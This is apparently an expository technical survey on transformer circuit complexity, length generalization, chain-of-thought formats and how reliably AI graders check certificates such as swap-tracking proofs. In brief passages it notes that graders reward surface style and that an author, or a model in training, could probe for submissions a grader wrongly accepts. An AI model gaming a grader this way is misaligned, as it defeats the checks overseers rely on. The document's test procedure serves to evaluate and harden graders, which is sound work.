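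Huang, Yang and colleagues found programs for 13 of 17 regular languages and proved that the other four have none. They then trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The transformers generalized to longer inputs for the 13 languages but not for the other four. The researchers chose their training settings using results at lengths up to 100, so only the range from 101 to 150 is a clean test. Whether a language had a program predicted the outcome much better than its circuit class did. A check's membership in TC0 is therefore weak evidence that a grader will learn a version of it that works on longer submissions.

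### How long the training examples must be

The theorem guarantees success once the training inputs are long enough, but it doesn't give the required length. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that for C-RASP programs of depth two or more, no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the program's size.

To see why, suppose such an algorithm existed. If two programs of the given size agreed on all strings up to the computed length, they would agree on every string, so we could decide whether any two programs are equivalent by testing finitely many strings. But for any system of polynomial equations, we can write a depth-two program that accepts only strings whose letter counts solve the equations, and accepts at least one string for each whole-number solution. The equations have no whole-number solution exactly when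 this program is equivalent to one that rejects every string. We could therefore decide whether any system of polynomial equations has a whole-number solution, which is impossible by the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem.

A sufficient length still exists for any particular check, and for simple checks it may be short. Chen, Ma and Li showed in 2025 that a length polynomial in the program's largest constant is enough for programs of depth one, which include majority. For transformers that use a fixed number of bits throughout, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues give a computable bound exponential in the size of the program and prove that some programs need exponential length. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) obtains a polynomial bound by measuring strings after compression, so that a thousand repetitions of the same block count as a short string.

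The number of training examples matters too. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) bounds the error rate on longer random strings by a constant divided by N × a(K), where N is the number of training strings and K is their maximum length. a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K trials, each succeeding with probability 1/s, where s is the number of different symbols. C is an upper limit on the number of state changes needed to reveal a difference between the learned checker and the correct one.

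With two symbols and C = 15, a(K) is 1 in 32,768 at K = 15, so almost every training string is uninformative. At K = 30, it is 57%. Doubling the length from 15 to 30 thus reduces the number of strings the bound requires by a factor of almost 19,000. Doubling it again, to 60, reduces the number by less than half. Below K = 15, the bound gives no guarantee, however many strings there are. For a developer with a fixed token budget, a few long examples may be far more useful than many short ones, until the examples are long enough that most are informative.

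The known values of C are much too large to use as training lengths for real models. The theorem also covers only networks with fixed precision and no position encodings. These networks can track only automata that never return to a state after leaving it, so they can't track the cups, which often return to earlier orders.

### Longer chains of thought

Written reasoning gives a grader enough sequential steps to track the cups, but the grader must also learn to continue the chain beyond the lengths it was trained on. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that chains decide only problems in TC0 if an extended C-RASP program can generate them from a fixed set of tokens. If TC0 differs from NC1, the idealised learner therefore cannot learn to track five cups from these chains. For some rate at which test lengths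 grow with training lengths, it fails at infinitely many training lengths.

This theorem does not contradict those showing that transformers with long chains can solve every problem in P, because those concern weights that someone has constructed rather than chains that a network can learn to extend. The trouble arises because the grader has to fetch swap number t from the prompt and find the latest value of something that has changed several times.

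Kraus and colleagues get round both with a different format. They give every item in the input its own marker, called a signpost, so that the network can match markers instead of counting positions. They also record both the old and new values at each change, so that the network can find the current value by counting changes instead of searching for the latest entry. In the list 1–2, 2–5, 1–3, position 1 changes from A to B and then from B to C. Changes into and out of B are equal in number, but there is one more change into C than out of it, so the cup at position 1 is C. With an unlimited supply of signposts, such chains can simulate any Turing machine in a number of tokens proportional to its running time, and the idealised learner generalises.

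A model can compute parity without signposts if it writes a suitable chain. It alternates "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it has written one more word than there are swaps in the list. The last word is the answer. This only requires comparing two counts and looking at the previous word, which C-RASP with fixed look-back can do.

In experiments with small transformers trained on up to 30 or 50 items, this format for parity worked at twice the training length, while an ordinary chain failed. For rearrangements of five objects, signposts let the models handle inputs up to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved the results further. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the three runs that did best on a validation set that included longer inputs.

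Similar formats helped three existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Using numbers as signposts generally improved their results on lists of 10 to 30 items. In another test, the models had to give the final values of a program's variables without any reasoning. All three did much better when a comment after each assignment recorded the old and new values. The same comments might help a grader that answers in one pass.

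A positive result from November 2025 seems at first to conflict with the TC0 barrier. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, prove that gradient descent, the standard training method, can teach a one-layer transformer to track rearrangements of five objects by writing a chain. How far this extends beyond the training length depends on the task:

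- If exactly one action leads from any state to any other, training on short problems is enough for much longer ones. The order of all five cups is an example, when any rearrangement is allowed.
- If many actions lead from one state to another, the range grows only by a constant factor. The position of a single cup is an example, since 24 of the 120 rearrangements move a cup from position 1 to position 2. Attention then spreads over irrelevant entries.

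For the second kind, the model can train on its own chains in stages. After training on chains it wrote for problems of length 2^k, it can solve problems of length 2^(k+1), up to the theorem's maximum length.

The results are compatible because their assumptions differ. In the 2025 task, every step has its own variable name, as in "c = g(b)", so longer problems need more names. Kraus and colleagues point out that this growing set of names plays the same role as their signposts.

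| | Kraus and colleagues, fixed tokens | Kraus and colleagues, signposts | Huang, Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The same set at every length | A new marker for each place | A new name for each step |
| Learner | Idealised: a simple network that fits all shorter examples | Idealised in the same way | Gradient descent |
| What it can learn to do on longer inputs | Problems in TC0 only | Any computable problem | Track five objects, up to a maximum length |

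Both papers support a reasoning format for graders that numbers the swaps and repeats the number on each line. The 2025 theorem also suggests writing out the order of all the cups instead of following one cup at a time, although its proof covers only a one-layer network on an artificial task.

### Trained checkers with rare errors

*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, by Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, reports an experiment on networks trained specifically as checkers. Each network receives two binary numbers and a proposed sum, and must accept the sum if it is right. During training it also received the correct sum, the carries and other intermediate results. The researchers trained 150 networks for each number length and tested them on held-out pairs of numbers. Before that test, the networks had to pass two checks without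 error. Each check used up to 20,000 pairs, each with its correct sum and every version of that sum with one wrong bit.

| Bits per number | Networks with errors on the held-out pairs | Median number of errors among those networks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 of 150 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 of 150 | 5 |
| 12 | 44 of 150 | 15.5 |

At 12 bits, the held-out set contained about 59 million examples, and a typical faulty network was wrong on about one in four million. The share of faulty networks rose with length, but this does not prove that longer sums are harder to learn, because the earlier checks had a fixed maximum size and covered a smaller share of the possible pairs as length increased.

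The errors were hard to find. At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty networks failed on the same example. Random sampling would need 3,010,601 of the 3,145,728 held-out examples to have a 95% chance of exposing all ten. Testing only correct sums and sums with an error in one of the three highest bits was more efficient, but it missed about a tenth of the error locations at 10 bits and a fifth at 12 bits. One faulty network made no errors in this smaller set.

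These networks had an exact task and unusually detailed training. Graders of prose and code can also learn to reward features that often accompany correct work instead of correctness itself. For example, judges without tools preferred incorrect programs by GPT-4 to correct ones. Such a grader may score well on ordinary submissions but fail when a wrong answer has the usual style of a right one. A process reward model can make this mistake at every step, so a longer solution has more steps it can misjudge.

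### A test procedure

Suppose a grader has trained on cups certificates of up to 128 swaps, with one numbered line per swap. A program can generate any number of test certificates with reliable labels. The developer should not use the final test set to make any decision about the model, including which training run is best.

1. **Go beyond the training length.** Test at 128, 160, 192 and 256 swaps, and at the longest length the grader will meet in use. Report separately how often it accepts right work and how often it rejects wrong work, because a grader that rejects every long certificate still scores 50% on a balanced set. At each length, include lists with an unusual mix of swaps, such as mostly 1–2.
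2. **Plant one error at each position.** Write a wrong order after step k, then continue correctly from that order to the end. Exactly one step is wrong and the final claim is false. Repeat this for every k from 1 to 128. If the tester changes one order and leaves the rest alone, two neighbouring steps are usually wrong, which makes the error easier to find.
3. **Make the errors pass the cheap checks.** Choose the wrong order by rotating three cups, so that its parity is right and stays right to the end. Keep the length, line numbers and layout correct.
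4. **Submit correct work in an unfamiliar style.** Rename the cups V to Z, or describe the steps in sentences. Also submit wrong work in the style of the training data. If the verdicts follow the style more closely than the correctness, the grader is relying on surface features.

The second test should report a separate detection rate for each position. A grader that catches every error except those in the last eight steps has an average detection rate of 94%, but a dishonest author can fool it every time by putting errors in those steps. If the grader catches all of 300 random errors at one position, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of errors there. Doing this for all 128 positions takes 38,400 runs. The tester can use fewer runs by starting with ten per position, looking for weak regions, and then testing those with fresh examples.

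If a grader reasons before giving its verdict, the tester should repeat the procedure with the same token limit the grader has in actual use. Otherwise, a failure on long certificates could come from the test's limit alone. For tasks other than the cups, wrong examples will need to pass different simple checks. A wrong proof should cite real theorems, and a wrong program should compile and pass the tests its author could see.

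### Why passing tests cannot certify the circuit

A grader that passes all these tests may still have a rare fault. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis ask how many labelled examples it takes to rule out every checker except the correct one when the verdicts are the only evidence. That number depends on which other checkers are possible.

Adding one gate to a correct threshold circuit of depth at least two can make it wrong on a single chosen input, without changing its depth or its output on any other input. The added gate recognises the chosen input and forces the wrong output. A circuit with n input bits has 2ⁿ such faulty versions, one for each possible input. Testing one input exposes only the version that fails on it, so ruling them all out takes 2ⁿ tests. For lists of 100 swaps with a claimed order, encoded in 407 bits, that means 2^407 tests.

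Without the extra gate, polynomially many examples are enough to certify some functions, so one gate can make an easily certified function practically impossible to certify. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove the same for log-precision transformers with averaging hard attention, where the enlargement is one attention head in the last layer and six extra entries in each vector. This is tiny compared with the spare capacity of a real grader.

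The problem becomes tractable if we accept a small share of errors, because for any fixed error rate, polynomially many well-chosen examples can rule out every checker in these classes that exceeds it. But an error rate of 0.1% on inputs of 407 bits still allows about 2^397 wrong verdicts. This may be acceptable if submissions resemble random draws from the test distribution, but it is much less reassuring if an author, or a model in training, can keep trying submissions until one gets a wrong verdict.

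The theorem counts checkers that could exist, and training may never produce most of them. It is not known whether training makes certification easier. The addition checkers are a reason for caution, because nobody planted faults in them, yet at 12 bits 40 of the 44 faulty networks shared no errors with one another.

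## Judging how far the theorems apply to a grader of fixed size

A commercial grader has one set of weights, a fixed number of layers and a context window of perhaps 256,000 tokens. Circuit classes describe what happens as the input length n grows without limit, so one can object that they don't apply to such a grader.

Changing a circuit family at every length up to 256,000 leaves it in the same class, because membership depends only on how the family behaves as the length grows without limit. A constant-depth family could even contain a complete table of verdicts for each of those lengths and reject everything longer. So every check on submissions that fit in the window is in AC0, including tracking the cups, and Liu's remark that a single circuit is only a lookup table applies to every grader on the market. Knowing whether TC0 equals NC1 would not settle whether a particular grader can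 check 500 swaps. If the classes differ, a modest network might still track the cups through a billion swaps, and if they are equal, the circuits that prove it might be too large to build for a list of 50.

As the objection says, class membership alone doesn't determine what a grader can check at n = 500. But a lookup table has to fit in the weights, and 70 billion weights can hold a full table of final orders only up to 11 swaps. For longer lists the grader has to compute the final order, and whether it can depends on how many layers and weights the computation takes at that length.

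Sequential steps can matter even when the input never changes size. Liu gives the example of Sudoku, which always has 81 cells. In an easy puzzle, a program can fill many blanks at once by looking at each one's row, column and square. In a hard one, the blanks depend on each other, so the program has to search and backtrack. Liu reports an experiment by Wewer and colleagues in which diffusion models solved easy puzzles by filling in all the digits at once but failed on hard ones. The models did best when they filled in one digit at a time.

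### How many layers for how many swaps

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculate how many layers are enough at a given length. Their result covers every regular language, so it covers the cups. The network combines the swaps in pairs, like the logarithmic-depth circuit. For a list of n swaps with one token each, it needs

4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers,

where the brackets mean rounding up. That is 33 layers for 128 swaps, 45 for 1,000 and 85 for a million. A looped network needs eight layers per doubling instead of four, and nine at the end. In every round it has to work out which positions still take part, while a network with separate layers can have this built into each layer.

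The formula can also be solved for a length that a fixed number of layers can handle. This length is 64 swaps with 32 layers and 262,144 swaps with 80. The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 for the same depths, apparently because it leaves out the rounding.

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained networks on 100 million lists of even rearrangements of five objects, with the correct running product as the label at every position. They recorded the last position at which a network was still at least 95% accurate and kept the best of several training runs. For networks with 6 to 24 layers and vectors of 512 numbers, this length n followed the line

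layers = 4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8.

| Layers | Swaps or rearrangements the construction can handle | Length predicted by the trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 55 |
| 24 | 16 | About 310 |
| 32 | 64 | About 1,000 (extrapolated) |
| 80 | 262,144 | About 1 million (extrapolated) |

The trained networks did better than the construction at small depths. This is consistent with the theorem, which proves that a certain number of layers is enough but not that fewer would fail. No known theorem shows that a 20-layer network of ordinary width must fail at 128 swaps. Chen and colleagues' unconditional bound concerns a different task and applies only to extremely long inputs.

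The last row of the table extrapolates very far, since no training list had more than 1,024 entries. The line also depends on the training method. It predicts a length of 31 for eight layers, but the eight-layer networks that He and colleagues trained on the same kind of task were accurate up to about 110. Such an estimate could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of three or four.

Making a network wider helps much less than adding layers. With six layers, each doubling of the width added only about seven positions. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need vectors of about 12 million numbers to reach position 128. More layers are therefore a better sign than more weights alone that a one-pass grader can handle longer sequential checks.

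For some checks, the number of tokens is a tighter limit than the number of layers. To decide whether a network of n points connects two of them, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses 18 + 2 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, n² tokens for the map and n³ blank tokens. For 128 points, that is 32 layers and over two million tokens. A context window of 256,000 tokens has room for 63 points, which 30 layers can handle. The paper's figure of 2.1 billion points for an 80-layer neural network would require about 10^28 blank tokens.

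Extra layers may help much less with P-complete checks, such as deriving the consequences of if-then rules. A network whose number of layers grows only as a power of log n cannot do these checks at every length unless every problem in P has polynomial-size circuits whose depth is a power of log n.

### What models answer without written reasoning

The networks in these experiments did nothing but track five objects. General language models manage far less when they have to answer at once.

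*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on looking up the values of several keys and adding them to a running sum. It measured the largest number of keys a model could handle in a single turn while still being right at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, none of the four models named in the results got beyond six keys. The four were Qwen3 32B, Gemma3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 with 670 billion parameters and Kimi K2 with about a trillion. With a chain of thought, the number of keys rose significantly.

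Looking up and adding six values, or even six thousand, is well within TC0, so the depth limit in the theorems can't be the cause of the failure. Training probably never produced a method for adding many looked-up values in one pass.

*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) reports an even earlier breakdown. Models that followed a finite-state machine at one action per turn failed completely when a turn contained two. Letting them write down the state after the first action restored much of the lost accuracy. With a fixed table of all pairs of actions, they could have handled these turns without writing anything down.

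Results also depend heavily on how the input is formatted. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measures how many repeated items a model can count exactly. A representative frontier model counted correctly up to 317 items, apart from a few slips, and then failed within a narrow range. Another counted the letter "a" up to 89 times when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 times when section signs separated them. Some of these models reason before they answer, so an error may have occurred in the reasoning text, and the figures don't cleanly measure a single pass. They do show that a limit found with one layout may not hold for another.

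*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) uses a test very similar to the cups. Four letters stand in four boxes, the list contains 2 to 24 swaps, and the model either writes every step or gives only the answer. In earlier pilots with five unlabelled boxes, the small models got almost every step wrong even when they wrote the steps out, so the final version labels each box and repeats each swap. In a third condition, the prompt gives the start of a solution but replaces one arrangement with a different valid one. If the model continues from the altered arrangement, it is using the written state. The same replacement would show whether a reasoning grader follows its own working. But with only four letters the task is in TC0, so a model's failure to answer directly would not show that the task needs more depth than one pass has.

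Reasoning raises the limit but does not remove it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests frontier reasoning models on four kinds of state tracking. The models did well on tasks where the machine never returns to a state it has left, and on the larger group of aperiodic tasks, which involve no cycles. On the two harder kinds, accuracy fell to chance when the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

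One of these harder kinds involves only solvable groups, such as the rearrangements of four cups, and TC0 circuits can handle it. The other includes the rearrangements of five cups, which TC0 circuits probably can't handle. The models' accuracy collapsed on both, though they should have done clearly better on the first if the boundary of TC0 determined performance. The line between success and failure was closer to the one between checks without parity and checks with it, a distinction that also matters for whether a learned shortcut works on longer inputs.

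### Repeated prompts and padding

Some tricks improve a model's immediate answers without any visible reasoning. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave the model the whole prompt twice. They tested seven models in February and March 2025, across 70 model-benchmark combinations. Repetition was significantly better in 47 of them and significantly worse in none. They used a lenient threshold for significance, so a handful of these results could be chance, but chance would not explain 47 significant improvements and no significant declines.

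The largest reported gain came from a task built to show the effect, in which the model reads a list of 50 names and is asked for the 25th. Repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.33% to 97.33%. Tokens in the second copy of the list can attend to the question in the first copy of the prompt, while tokens in the first list cannot because the question comes after them.

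Padding the prompt with full stops to the length of the repeated prompt did not help, so the benefit of repetition did not come from the extra length. This agrees with the small experiments described earlier, in which filler helped only models trained with it. When the models reasoned first, repetition made little difference, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties.

A later test on smaller models is less favourable. In *PARTREP* (2026), repeating the whole prompt raised Qwen 2.5-3B's average accuracy by over 1.6 percentage points but lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 62.5% to 60.3%. On the same exam, Gemma 4's score fell from 74.0% to 72.9% and Llama 3.2's rose from 54.1% to 54.8%.

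Repeating the prompt changes which tokens can use which information, but it does not add layers, so a one-pass grader remains in TC0 however often the prompt repeats. Repetition is most likely to help when the submission comes before the rubric or the question. Putting the rubric first may achieve part of the gain with fewer tokens, and it also works for submissions that fill more than half of the context window and are therefore too long to repeat.

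### The dispute over "Hallucination Stations"

While the finite-size objection gives the theorems too little weight, some writers give them too much. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, claim that beyond a certain complexity, language models can neither carry out a task nor verify that someone else has done it correctly. They include agents built on language models. Their case rests on the computational complexity of running the model. Written out in full, an argument of this kind has four steps:

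1. A forward pass compares every pair of tokens, so on N tokens a fixed network performs on the order of N² operations.
2. By the time hierarchy theorem, some tasks need more, such as N³.
3. A language model therefore cannot carry out these tasks.
4. Checking a result can take as many operations as producing it, so the model cannot verify such results either.

For a single pass, the third step holds for sufficiently long inputs. At realistic lengths, the constant factors matter more. A network with 70 billion weights performs about 140 billion multiplications and additions per token, not counting attention. On 1,000 tokens it performs 1.4 × 10^14 operations, while a task that takes exactly N³ operations needs only 10^9. The task requires more operations than the network performs only when the input exceeds about 370,000 tokens, which is more than the context window holds.

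The depth of a computation is a much better guide to whether one pass can do it than the total number of operations. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, but they can all happen at the same time, so the task is in TC0. Tracking the cups takes only n updates, yet a fixed number of layers probably can't do it for every n.

Longer output undermines the third step. Every token the model writes adds another forward pass, and a polynomial number of tokens is enough to solve any problem in P. Chen and colleagues prove, without relying on an unproved assumption, that writing intermediate results can help. Their task is a sequence of L table look-ups. A one-layer decoder that writes L intermediate results needs few parameters, while an L-layer decoder that answers at once needs a number of parameters that grows as a power of the input length. The third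 step holds for a model with a fixed token limit, but only for inputs long enough to exhaust the limit.

The fourth step does not account for certificates that one pass can check, such as the order of the cups after every swap or a satisfying assignment for a 3-SAT list. It is correct for many bare answers, such as the final order of the cups with no working shown, and for statements with no known short certificate, such as the claim that no delivery plan is cheaper than the one submitted.

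Tools weaken the argument further, particularly for agents, because an interpreter can run a program for as many steps as the task needs. The model still has to write a correct program, but the number of operations in a forward pass does not determine whether it can.

The claim still holds for a grader with a fixed token budget, no tools and no certificate to read. Some statements are also beyond what any feasible system can check in general. These limits apply to people and ordinary software too, so they are no reason to distrust language models in particular.

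### Typical inputs, knowledge and vague criteria

If a check is outside a class, every circuit family in the class is wrong on some inputs, but possibly on very few. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this point about proofs that language models must sometimes produce false answers. Many of these proofs construct an input specifically to defeat the model, and the paper concludes that false answers can still be made negligibly rare.

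A grader's failures being rare is reassuring only if nobody is searching for the inputs that cause them. The ceiling results are stronger than ordinary class results because they cover random inputs, but only for one distribution and for long enough lists. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the step from worst-case analysis to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge for the field.

Arithmetic on real hardware adds uncertainty that an exact circuit does not have. If the grader's score is very close to one half, the verdict may change on another machine that adds the numbers in a different order. Kolaitis and Sengupta also point out that a model may pick its output token at random, even though the forward pass is deterministic. They add that layer normalisation, a standard rescaling of the vectors, can drastically change what a network can express, depending on how the proof models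 it.

A grader can also fail because it lacks a fact. Checking the year a bridge opened takes one table look-up, so it is among the easiest checks in terms of circuit complexity. But a grader that never learned the year cannot do it, and more layers or reasoning would not help. It needs a reference document or a search tool.

Other criteria don't define a correct verdict for every submission. A circuit class is a set of functions, each of which assigns one answer to every input. "The final order is CEBDA" defines such a function, but "the explanation is clear" does not until someone decides what counts as clear. If two careful people disagree about a submission, the rubric must be made more precise before anyone can ask whether a grader's network is deep enough to apply it.

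### How small errors add up

In a circuit, each small check is right every time. Suppose instead that a grader checks a cups certificate step by step and wrongly flags 1% of correct steps. With 128 steps and independent errors, a correct certificate passes with probability 0.99^128, or about 28%. For 95% of correct certificates to pass, the grader would have to wrongly flag only about 0.04% of correct steps.

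If the grader also overlooks 1% of wrong steps, its chance of missing a certificate's only wrong step stays at 1% whether the certificate has 10 steps or 1,000. So as the work gets longer, a grader that is equally likely to misjudge correct and wrong steps errs mainly by rejecting correct work.

The grader can reduce false alarms by checking each flagged step a second time and rejecting the certificate only if the second check flags it too. If errors are independent, 98.7% of correct certificates then pass, and the chance of missing a single wrong step rises only from 1% to about 2%. This takes just over one extra check per correct certificate on average. Ignoring a few flags works much less well. If the grader accepts any certificate with at most three flagged steps, 96% of correct certificates pass, but so do 87% of those with exactly one wrong step.

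The second check must be able to give a different answer from the first. Running the same weights on the same text without random sampling normally repeats any mistake. A differently worded prompt, another model or a short program is more useful, although two models may still share a weakness.

A grader that reasons in text also accumulates errors. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested models on arithmetic procedures with 5 to 95 steps. The average gap in accuracy between the shortest and longest procedures was about 43%. Models rarely corrected a wrong first answer later in the same output. So it is unwise to rely on a grader to detect its own errors, and running it again from the beginning is probably more useful than telling it to continue and double-check.

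### Which conclusions follow

The table assumes a grader with frozen weights. "One pass" means that it gives its verdict immediately, without tools.

| What is known | Conclusion about the grader | Does it follow? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check is outside TC0 | In one pass, it is wrong on some input at some length | Yes | One pass is a TC0 computation under the usual precision assumptions |
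| The check is outside TC0 | In one pass, it fails on inputs of 500 tokens | No | The class does not determine where failure begins |
| The check is in TC0 | It can do the check in one pass | No | Large models fail to add more than six looked-up values |
| Some 33-layer network can track the cups through 128 swaps | A 40-layer grader can do so | No | Suitable weights exist, but training may not have found them |
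| One-pass accuracy on long random lists has a low ceiling | It does badly in one pass on such lists | Yes, if they are long enough | The ceiling covers every choice of weights, but only this distribution |
| The check is outside TC0 | It cannot do the check with reasoning, a certificate or a tool | No | Each of these can supply the missing sequential work |
| No polynomial-time program can do the check | Polynomial-length reasoning and polynomial-time tools cannot make it right on every input | Yes | A polynomial-time program could simulate the whole system |
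| The grader fails a test | The check is too deep for one pass | No | Layout, training or missing knowledge may be the cause |
| Every step of a certificate is easy to check | It is reliable on the whole certificate | No | A 1% false alarm rate rejects 72% of correct work with 128 steps |
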